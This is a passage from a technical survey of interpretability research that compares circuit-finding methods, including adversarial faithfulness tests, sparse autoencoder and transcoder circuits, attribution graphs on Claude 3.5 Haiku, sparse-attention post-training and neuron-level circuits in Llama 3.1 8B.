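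An adversary can be too strong as well. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant parts each randomly raise or lower the right word's score by 0.01 on a given sentence. Together they have little effect, but an adversary that removes only the 500 or so that raise the score lowers it by about 5. Even a correct circuit could fail this test. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary remove the same parts for every sentence in a batch, so it can't pick out the parts that happen to help on each one.

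The result still depends on how long the attack runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues attacked their complete set of subcomponents, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. They argue that a faithful explanation doesn't need to survive every possible attack, but researchers must still decide how strong the adversary should be. Even a four-step attack on their 150-subcomponent circuit lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

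### What the criticism leaves standing

These failures are evidence against the pruning method and against judging circuits only by their size and task loss. Drori says explicitly that they show little about whether sparse training is a good idea. Most direct connections in a weight-sparse model are still certain to be absent, whichever circuit a search selects. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post that defends the approach, gives this certainty as its main advantage.

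Some of the evidence for sparse models, such as the tests of single weights in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, doesn't depend on pruning. Gao and colleagues also used their bracket-counting circuit to make correct predictions about the full model's mistakes on new inputs, a kind of test that Drori's IOI circuits failed.

The comparison between sparse and dense models is less secure, because it relies on the same search. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Drori tried one such measure, ranking nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss and counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but the scores are hard to interpret. Many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere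 and may only have kept the model's activations in their normal range, so leaving them out might be harmless.

Drori also called for similar checks on attribution graphs, but expected these graphs to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly minimise the task loss. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that one method for building them can misrepresent a known circuit in a toy model.

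### A stricter comparison in image models

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, improved the search in response to some of these problems and used it on vision transformers, which classify images. Zhang made the sparse models by removing 70% or 90% of the weights from trained dense models, then training them further to recover some of the lost accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as alligators, Zhang used the search to look for the nodes that determine whether the model assigns an image to that class.

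Zhang made three main changes to the search:

- The circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels.
- Each normalisation step divided by at least as much as it does in the full model, so removing nodes could not amplify the rest.
- Circuits from different models had to match their own models equally well before Zhang compared their sizes.

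The measure of agreement in the last step is Cohen's κ,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of images on which circuit and model agree, and c is the share expected by chance. If the model assigns 10% of images to a class and the circuit assigns none, they agree on 90% of the images. But c is also 90%, so κ is 0. Using plain agreement would make this useless circuit look good.

Under these rules, the pruned models' circuits were no smaller than the dense model's. They contained between 15.6% and 15.9% of the nodes, compared with 15.0%, or about 11,000, in the dense model. They contained far fewer weights, but only because Zhang had removed weights throughout those models. Without the limit on normalisation, the dense model's circuits lost much more accuracy than those of the sparsest models, so the pruned models' circuits could look smaller. The same effect could explain some of Gao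 and colleagues' 16-fold difference, since their search doesn't limit normalisation.

Mean ablation may make the pruned models' circuits larger. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of the nodes with their means, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. The pruned models' circuits may therefore need more nodes to keep working. With values from other images instead of means, one of the models with 90% of weights removed no longer had clearly larger circuits than the dense model, although one with 70% removed still did.

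Another experiment gives some support to learned masks. Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without further training, which damaged its performance on every class. For each class, Zhang then restored only the removed weights in that class's original circuit. This undid 81% or 93% of the total damage, depending on how Zhang chose the weights to remove. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random parts of the model undid at most 42%. The circuits therefore contained much of what the model needs for each class, although this doesn't show that an explanation of their nodes would be right.

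Zhang's size comparison doesn't refute the results for models trained with sparse weights. Zhang suggests the results may differ because a model that has few weights for much of its training can organise its computation around them, while pruning a trained model removes connections from a computation that developed without that limit. To test this, Zhang proposes training the same vision models with sparse weights from the start.

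## Can a dense model be rewritten as a sparser graph?

Almost every language model in use is dense, and a sparse model of similar ability takes far more compute to train. Several groups have therefore looked for a sparser graph inside an existing model. Some describe the model in new units without changing its weights. Others train a second model to imitate it, or retrain the model itself until it uses fewer connections.

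| Method | What becomes sparse | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | The units active on one input | The calculation that leads from one feature to the next |
| Transcoders | The units that stand in for an MLP | How attention chooses its targets |
| Jacobian SAEs | The connections across one MLP | Attention |
| Parameter decomposition | The pieces of the weights that one input uses | A certain way to tell which pieces those are |
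| Bridges | The weights of a second model tied to the first | Whether both models compute in the same way |
| Sparse attention | The links between token positions | The weights, which stay dense |

### Features as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M. An SAE rewrites an activation x as

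x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the error, meaning whatever the features miss. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. These SAEs have 64 features for every dimension of the activation, so a vector of 512 numbers gets 32,768 features.

The features and the error add up to exactly x, so replacing x with their sum changes nothing in the model. This let Marks and colleagues treat each feature and each error at each token position as a separate node. They scored the nodes with integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path, and kept those that scored above a threshold. They chose the edges similarly.

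They tested the method on a benchmark of subject–verb agreement with four sentence structures:

| Structure | Prompt | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | "are" or "is" |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | "like" or "likes" |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | "does" or "do" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | "have" or "has" |

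Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few of the feature nodes destroyed the preference. These figures cover only layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

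The node count also makes the feature circuits look simpler than they are, because a feature node carries one number, while an error node carries a whole vector and could contain almost anything. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes from the circuits, the model did much worse, so some of the circuits' performance depended on nodes that nobody can interpret. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes hurt performance less.

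They raised the threshold until the circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause had only 86 nodes, so that a person could label it. One of its two pathways detects the subject's number and promotes matching verbs. The other uses features that detect the end of the clause to carry the number forward to the verb's position. This is a sensible account of the grammar, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21. Gao and colleagues write that SAE circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour, presumably meaning to explain it almost completely.

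Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than neurons, but an interpretable feature isn't necessarily something the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the features got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a feature for "cat" even if the network hasn't been trained.

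The finding is a good reason not to take such scores as evidence about the model. It is a weaker objection to a circuit that passes an ablation test, because a random transformer has no grammatical skill for a circuit to explain. Marks and colleagues also report a result that depends on the features' labels being roughly right. They trained a classifier to guess people's professions from text in which gender predicted profession perfectly, then removed the features that a person judged to be about gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the rate at which its answers matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The labels were good enough to predict the effect of removing the features, although the model may still not compute in these units.

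### Replacing the MLPs

Connections between SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing a connection through all of them produces either an enormous circuit or one that mixes the model's general behavior with its behavior on a single input.

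A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output directly from its input, using a wider layer of sparsely active features. Suppose feature s has activation a and writes the vector d to the residual stream, and a later feature t reads the stream along the vector e. If no attention head or other component comes between them, s contributes

a × (d · e)

to the input of t. The number d · e comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every text, while a depends on the text. With d · e at 0.5 and a at 4, the contribution is 2. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* combines transcoders with SAEs, so that the effect of each node follows from the graph without a gradient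 approximation.

### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic present the most developed version of this idea in *Circuit Tracing*. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

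To explain why the model gives a particular next token after a particular prompt, they build a graph in five steps:

1. Replace all the MLPs with the transcoder's features. The result is a replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and record every head's attention proportions and the factors by which normalisation rescales the stream. Fix the replacement model's values at these.
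3. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP's output, add the difference back as an error node.
4. Make a node for each active feature, each input token, each error and each likely next token. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times the fixed connection from source to target.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

Fixing the attention and normalisation removes every nonlinearity except the threshold at which a feature becomes active. A feature's input is therefore exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If three edges contribute 2, 1.5 and −0.5, the input is 3. These contributions don't have to be estimated from a gradient that might be zero.

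For the pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all the edges and scale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. Its square, A², contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. If a token supplies 60% of a feature's input and the feature supplies half of the output's, that path counts for 0.3. Because the signs are gone, two strong routes that cancel each other both count as strong, so this pruning is unlikely to drop them together.

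Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. On one prompt about an acronym, a 236-node graph accounted for 87% of the input to the important nodes, weighted by influence, but a 27-node graph accounted for only 58%. After pruning, researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and usually present a diagram with a few dozen supernodes or fewer.

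Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a model with nine billion weights takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 processor.

### Adding 36 and 59

One example is Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". The graph has separate pathways for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. For the last digit, features that detect a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature that is active when the model adds two such numbers. This feature promotes sums ending in 5. For the approximate size, features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The two pathways combine near the end of the model to give 95.

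The feature for "6 plus 9" might seem unnecessary, since the model could presumably go straight from the digits to "ends in 5". It can't do so in one step. Let h(x, y) be the input to a feature when the digits are x and y. Since h just adds a contribution from x to a contribution from y,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate layer of features that works like a lookup table, with each feature covering a few combinations of digits.

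To test the graph, the team set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal values and observed the effect on the others. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 shut down the last-digit pathway and left the estimate of size mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98 with high confidence, as expected if it had added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such numbers.

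The tests are better evidence for two separate pathways than for any single edge. The researchers usually changed several features at once, held the attention patterns fixed, and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

### Why each graph covers one prompt

The graph for 36 + 59 doesn't describe how Haiku adds 12 and 7. It contains only the few of the 30 million features that are active on that prompt, and its edges through attention depend on that prompt's attention patterns.

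Researchers could instead use the part of each connection that doesn't depend on the prompt, d · e. Ameisen and colleagues call these parts global weights and found most of them hard to interpret. For a feature that makes the research model name a game, many of the strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. The interference between overlapping features, described earlier, causes this. It can produce a large weight between two features that are never active together, and such a weight has no effect.

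One remedy weights each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together. If V is the global weight from source i to target j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, the adjusted weight is

V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ).

A connection with V = 5 between features that never occur together drops to 0. One with V = 0.2 rises to 0.8 if its source has an activation of 4 whenever the target is active. With this adjustment, far more of the game feature's connections made sense. But a source that switches the target off will rarely be active at the same time as the target, so the formula discards the connection that explains why the target is inactive.

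Ameisen and colleagues found global weights much clearer when they looked only at features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the remaining edges made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Narrowing the domain removes interference from unrelated features, but researchers have to choose the domain first.

Freezing attention also means that a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting step, in which a head found "Sally" by attending to the word after the previous "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to B being the correct option, without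 showing how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year.

### Does the graph describe the model or its replacement?

The replacement with frozen attention gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. This match is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. Without error nodes or frozen attention, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the result. Gao and colleagues object more generally that circuits of this kind may reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions as well as the model's mechanisms.

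Some of the gap is reconstruction error, which was about 11.5% for the research model's largest transcoder and 21.7% for Haiku's, on a normalised scale. The graph represents this error as error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. In one case, someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph didn't show how Haiku recognised the request.

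Even a transcoder with no error could reach the right outputs through different steps than the original model. For example, when the prompt is "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and each layer has a separate transcoder, the graph contains a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activate more Copenhagen features. A cross-layer feature can write to all those layers directly, so the chain collapses into the first layer, and the average path through the graph shrinks from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the signal layer by layer.

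Ameisen and colleagues accept that faithfulness isn't guaranteed and test for it afterwards. For pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating one feature affected the other in the original model. They also made the same change in the original model and in the frozen replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they already differed by about 0.4 on a normalised scale, and the difference grew greatly over further layers. Transcoders with more features, which reconstruct the activations better, did slightly worse on this test. An attribution graph is therefore fairly good evidence about single steps in the model's computation, but its long chains are closer to hypotheses.

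Researchers use the method despite these problems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku in a range of contexts. Researchers from five organisations have also published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research.

### Sparser connections

Training a transcoder makes its units sparse but doesn't directly reward sparse connections between units. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds such a reward. The method trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and each keeps only its k largest features on any token. The Jacobian is a table of slopes, which measure how much each output feature would change if each input feature changed slightly. At most k² of its entries can be nonzero, or 1,024 if k is 32. The method trains the two SAEs both to reconstruct the activations and to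 make as many of these entries as possible close to zero, so that each input feature affects only a few output features.

The method leaves the model unchanged and looks for features that give the MLP's existing calculation few connections. The entries are slopes, so, like attribution scores, they can miss the effects of large changes.

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. Gao and colleagues cite two versions, attribution-based and stochastic, that split the weights into a sum of simple components and try to make each input depend on few of them. Consider a layer whose weights form the matrix

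[2 1; 1 2],

written row by row. No entry is zero, so the layer looks dense. But it is the sum of [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] and [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]. For the input (1, 1), the second of these matrices outputs (0, 0), and for the input (1, −1) the first one does. If the layer only ever receives multiples of these two inputs, each input uses just one piece.

The pieces are meant to add up to the model's own weights, so this approach largely avoids the problem of a replacement that works differently from the original model. The method must still identify which pieces an input uses, which brings back the problems of learned masks. This is why the circuit for "The princess lost" grew from six pieces to 150 when the search had to withstand an adversary.

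### Bridges to a sparse model

Gao and colleagues tried to connect their weight-sparse models to dense ones. They took a trained four-layer dense model and trained a sparse model alongside it, with a bridge between the two before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations.

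Training combines the usual prediction loss with three others:

- The encoder must predict the sparse activations from the dense ones, and the decoder must do the reverse. The loss is the squared error, normalised for scale.
- The dense model runs up to some point, a bridge converts its activations, and the sparse model finishes the calculation. The loss is the KL divergence from the dense model's own predictions.
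- The sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes, with the same loss.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, counting attention and MLPs separately. Each block can run in its sparse or dense version, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but they use only those that switch between sparse and dense once.

They tested the bridges by steering the dense model with changes designed in the sparse one. They pruned the sparse model to find its circuit for closing a string, which resembled the nine-edge circuit described earlier. Then they picked the channel that encodes the quote type and computed how it would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted. They converted this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply.

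In the other test, the model had to follow "while True" with a colon and "return True" with a new line. A different sparse model, bridged to the same dense one, had a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. Steering this channel on a "return True" line made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

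Both results show that the dense model responds to the converted directions as expected, but not that it computes the quote type with anything like the sparse circuit's two neurons. The training losses compare the models between blocks, so inside a block the two could reach the same result differently. Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. One use they suggest is bridging a sparse model to a much larger dense one on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than covering everything the dense model can do.

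### Sparse attention after training

The remaining approach gives up on leaving the dense model as it is. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue the training of an existing model until its heads link very few tokens. (The work first appeared as *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*.)

In ordinary attention, every earlier token gets at least a tiny share of a head's attention. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each link between two tokens. If q is the query at one position and k is the key at the other, the gate is open with probability sigmoid(q · k), which is 50% when q · k is 0 and about 2% when it is −4. A closed gate passes on nothing. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. An automatic penalty enforces this limit by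 increasing the pressure to close gates when the loss is below the target and easing it when the loss is above.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target losses. The targets allow a small increase over the original loss, although Draye and colleagues describe the result as keeping it. A rise of 0.04 lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 4%. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. The training texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, but in a trial with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a one-billion-weight Llama model matched its dense counterpart at finding facts in long passages.

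They then counted how many heads and links each model needed to keep 90% of its preference for the right answer. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across IOI, year ranges and Python documentation, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

The reduction in links is less impressive than it sounds because the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer active links to begin with. Even a circuit with 97 times fewer links than the dense model's uses a larger share of its model's links. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the task has become more concentrated. For each model, the researchers reported whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smaller circuit. They ranked the parts separately for each prompt, but a ranking pooled across prompts gave similar results overall.

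Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace the role of attention heads, which attribution graphs leave out. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and measured which heads carried each edge between features. Accounting for 90% of an edge's weight took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse model. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed gates don't need to be tested. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. With so few heads, the researchers could also study why those heads attended to "large", and they found that the heads' keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large".

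However, a circuit in the retrained GPT-2 may not exist in the original. On the IOI and year-range tasks, the two versions shared only about 40–50% of their most important heads. Within a head, 5–10% of the sparse version's links were among that head's strongest links in the dense version, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues say they never aimed to preserve the old circuits and want the model to reorganise itself into something simpler. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of sparse attention. For someone who has to explain a model already in use, the low overlap is a bigger problem than the fine-tuning, because they would have to check every finding against the original.

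## Are the neurons of ordinary models already a sparse enough basis?

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders, transcoders or sparse models usually believe that a dense model's own neurons are poor units for a circuit. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with eight billion weights needs only a few hundred neurons for some tasks. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, also argued in 2026 that people can understand most neurons one at a time.

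These two claims are easy to confuse with each other, or with the claim that neurons have few connections. If a model chooses between "is" and "are" using 1,000 neurons that each respond to only one plural noun, every neuron is easy to understand, but the circuit is large. If it instead uses one neuron that responds to plural subjects, tax law and French poetry, the circuit is small, but the neuron is hard to describe. And if 200 neurons are enough for a task but each affects all the later ones, there are still up to 19,900 connections to explain.

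### Before or after the last matrix

Arora and colleagues mainly studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLP layers. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The product is the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. A matrix called the down-projection then combines all the layer's activations into the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

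Researchers can use either the activations or the 4,096 outputs as nodes. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons with learned features used the outputs. That choice may explain why Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 "neurons" to account for half of a smaller model's preference for the right verb.

The choice between activations and outputs matters because one neuron's effect is spread over many outputs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and writes along the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so it adds (1, −1, 1, 1) to the stream. A later neuron that reads along the same direction receives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. A circuit made of activations needs one node to carry this signal, while a circuit made of outputs needs four, because each output carries a quarter of it. In Llama, a neuron can spread its signal over 4,096 outputs.

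The nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons' sums together before this step would change what the model computes. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, however, leaves the predictions unchanged if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that training is therefore much more likely to line up concepts with single neurons than with single outputs. In support, they found that the activations' attribution scores had more extreme values than the outputs' scores, so fewer nodes added up to the same effect.

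### Two hundred nodes

They tested the idea on the four kinds of subject–verb agreement that Marks and colleagues had used. For each kind, they scored the nodes on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-scoring nodes, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

With integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP, which takes one backward pass instead of ten, eliminated this size difference. A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating only those neurons did nearly as much damage as ablating every neuron. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so a six-token input has about 2.75 million possible nodes, and the circuit keeps roughly one in 14,000.

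The SAE circuits had an advantage because they could include error nodes, but the neuron circuits matched them without any. RelP improved the neuron circuits more than the SAE circuits, and it didn't improve those from residual-stream SAEs, so a search better suited to SAEs might restore their lead. The team repeated the comparison on two Gemma 2 models and again got a hundredfold reduction from using activations, with neurons coming close to SAE features. They did not test transcoders, the units used in attribution graphs.

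They also describe RelP as the best attribution method on the MIB benchmark, where the units are whole heads and MLP layers. Their own results are less clear, because RelP and plain EAP had the same average distance from the full model, 0.08, over five tasks in Llama.

Matched sentences are hard to write for most behaviours, so the team also scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient, which amounts to comparing the activation with zero instead of with its value on a matched sentence. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The results were similar whether the test replaced neurons outside the circuit with means or zeros. The evaluation still used matched pairs, so these results show only that the search doesn't need them.

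The evidence about edges is weaker. Arora and colleagues scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, about 500,000 pairs. Their best method reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 edges. (They give this as 10% of the candidates, but it would be 20% of 500,000.) That is five times as many edges as 200 neurons could have between them. The test also seems to ablate only neurons that have lost all their incoming or all their outgoing edges, without cutting individual edges between the remaining neurons. The result therefore shows that the edge scores can pick out useful neurons, but not that the remaining edges are enough for the task.

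### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first identifies the state as Texas, then its capital as Austin. Arora and colleagues used 50 questions of this kind to look for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model.

For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They then picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups. To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

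| Group | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, usually in the expected way. With the "Texas" group suppressed, for example, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron to between zero and twice its normal activation was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

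These results show that small groups of neurons can control the answer and that their effects roughly fit their descriptions, but not that the 23 neurons are enough to produce the answer. The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons (91%). The researchers chose the 23 neurons because the neurons' descriptions made sense, so the match with Haiku's graph is less surprising than it looks.

They also removed 12 neurons from the circuits by hand, because these were active on every dataset and at many token positions. Comparing activations with zero gives such neurons high scores even if they carry no information about the question, as it does for the head in the earlier toy network that always outputs 3. The model may still need these neurons to work normally.

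The method also found recognisable neurons for arithmetic. On 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the team found, for each possible last digit of the answer, a neuron whose attribution score separated sums with that ending from the rest. For each of these neurons, when the team compared one sum of each kind, the same kind scored higher at least 90% of the time. Another neuron tracked whether the answer was odd or even.

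### Why Gao and colleagues found larger circuits

The two teams measured different things, so a circuit of 200 neurons in an eight-billion-weight model doesn't necessarily conflict with the large circuits that Gao and colleagues found in small dense models.

| | Arora and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts the test can ablate | MLP neurons | MLP neurons, attention channels, and points where blocks read or write the residual stream |
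| Replacement value | Average over the task's sentences | Average over the pretraining data |
| One neuron at two positions | Two nodes | One node |
| Search | Highest attribution scores | Learned mask |
| Measure of success | Preference between two verb forms | Probability of the right token |
| Main measure of size | Nodes | Edges |

The first row probably matters a great deal. In "The secretaries near the cars", attention has to carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the end of the phrase. Arora and colleagues leave every attention head running, so their 200 neurons don't include the components that perform this step. Gao and colleagues would have to include the relevant query, key and value channels in the circuit.

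The replacement values also make the agreement task easier. Like the means in the IOI test, averages over similar sentences preserve information about what kind of word comes next, so the neurons in the circuit only have to supply the number of the subject. An average over general text removes much more information, so the circuit has to supply more of it. The measure of success also makes the task easier, because "have" can remain more probable than "has" even if the model gives both words a low probability.

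Counting each position separately has the opposite effect. In the circuit for prepositional phrases, Arora and colleagues list 14 top neurons at the subject noun, and eight of them appear again at a later word. The circuit would be smaller if each neuron were counted the way Gao and colleagues count. But treating positions separately also lets the search keep a neuron where it helps and remove it where it doesn't. This works only if every sentence has the same structure.

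The search method and the reference inputs explain less of the difference in circuit size. Gao and colleagues searched with learned masks, which gave smaller circuits than attribution did in their models, so a poor search is unlikely to be the main reason they found large circuits in dense models. Arora and colleagues still found small circuits when they compared activations with zero instead of with the activations on a partner sentence.

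Counting edges instead of nodes increases the contrast. Some of the contrast may also come from the models themselves. Gao and colleagues' dense models are much smaller and follow the design of GPT-2, while Llama's neurons multiply two sums together. Arora and colleagues suspect that this newer design lets a model store more features without making its neurons less sparse, but they didn't test it. Neither team applied its procedure to the other's models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

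The small neuron circuits are also compatible with the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found between sparse and dense models by using the same procedure on both. Arora and colleagues showed that a dense model can need few neurons for a task, but they didn't test a weight-sparse model, which might need fewer still.

### Can people understand neurons one at a time?

A small circuit may still consist of neurons that nobody can describe. One example is the highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun in the prepositional-phrase circuit. Arora and colleagues looked at the text that activates it most and concluded that it goes negative on plural subjects in English. The automatic description of the negative side begins "direct references to objects or concepts", which doesn't help explain grammar. The positive side responds, less cleanly, to plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and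 Portuguese.

Goodfire's researchers call the two sides of a neuron its poles. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most poles have one main job. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models.

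These percentages are for individual poles, and a neuron with two clear poles can still do two different things. If a neuron's poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

Much of the essay explains why researchers came to expect something worse. The best-known example is InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 paper that made it famous, now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and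 cars, which share the V shape.

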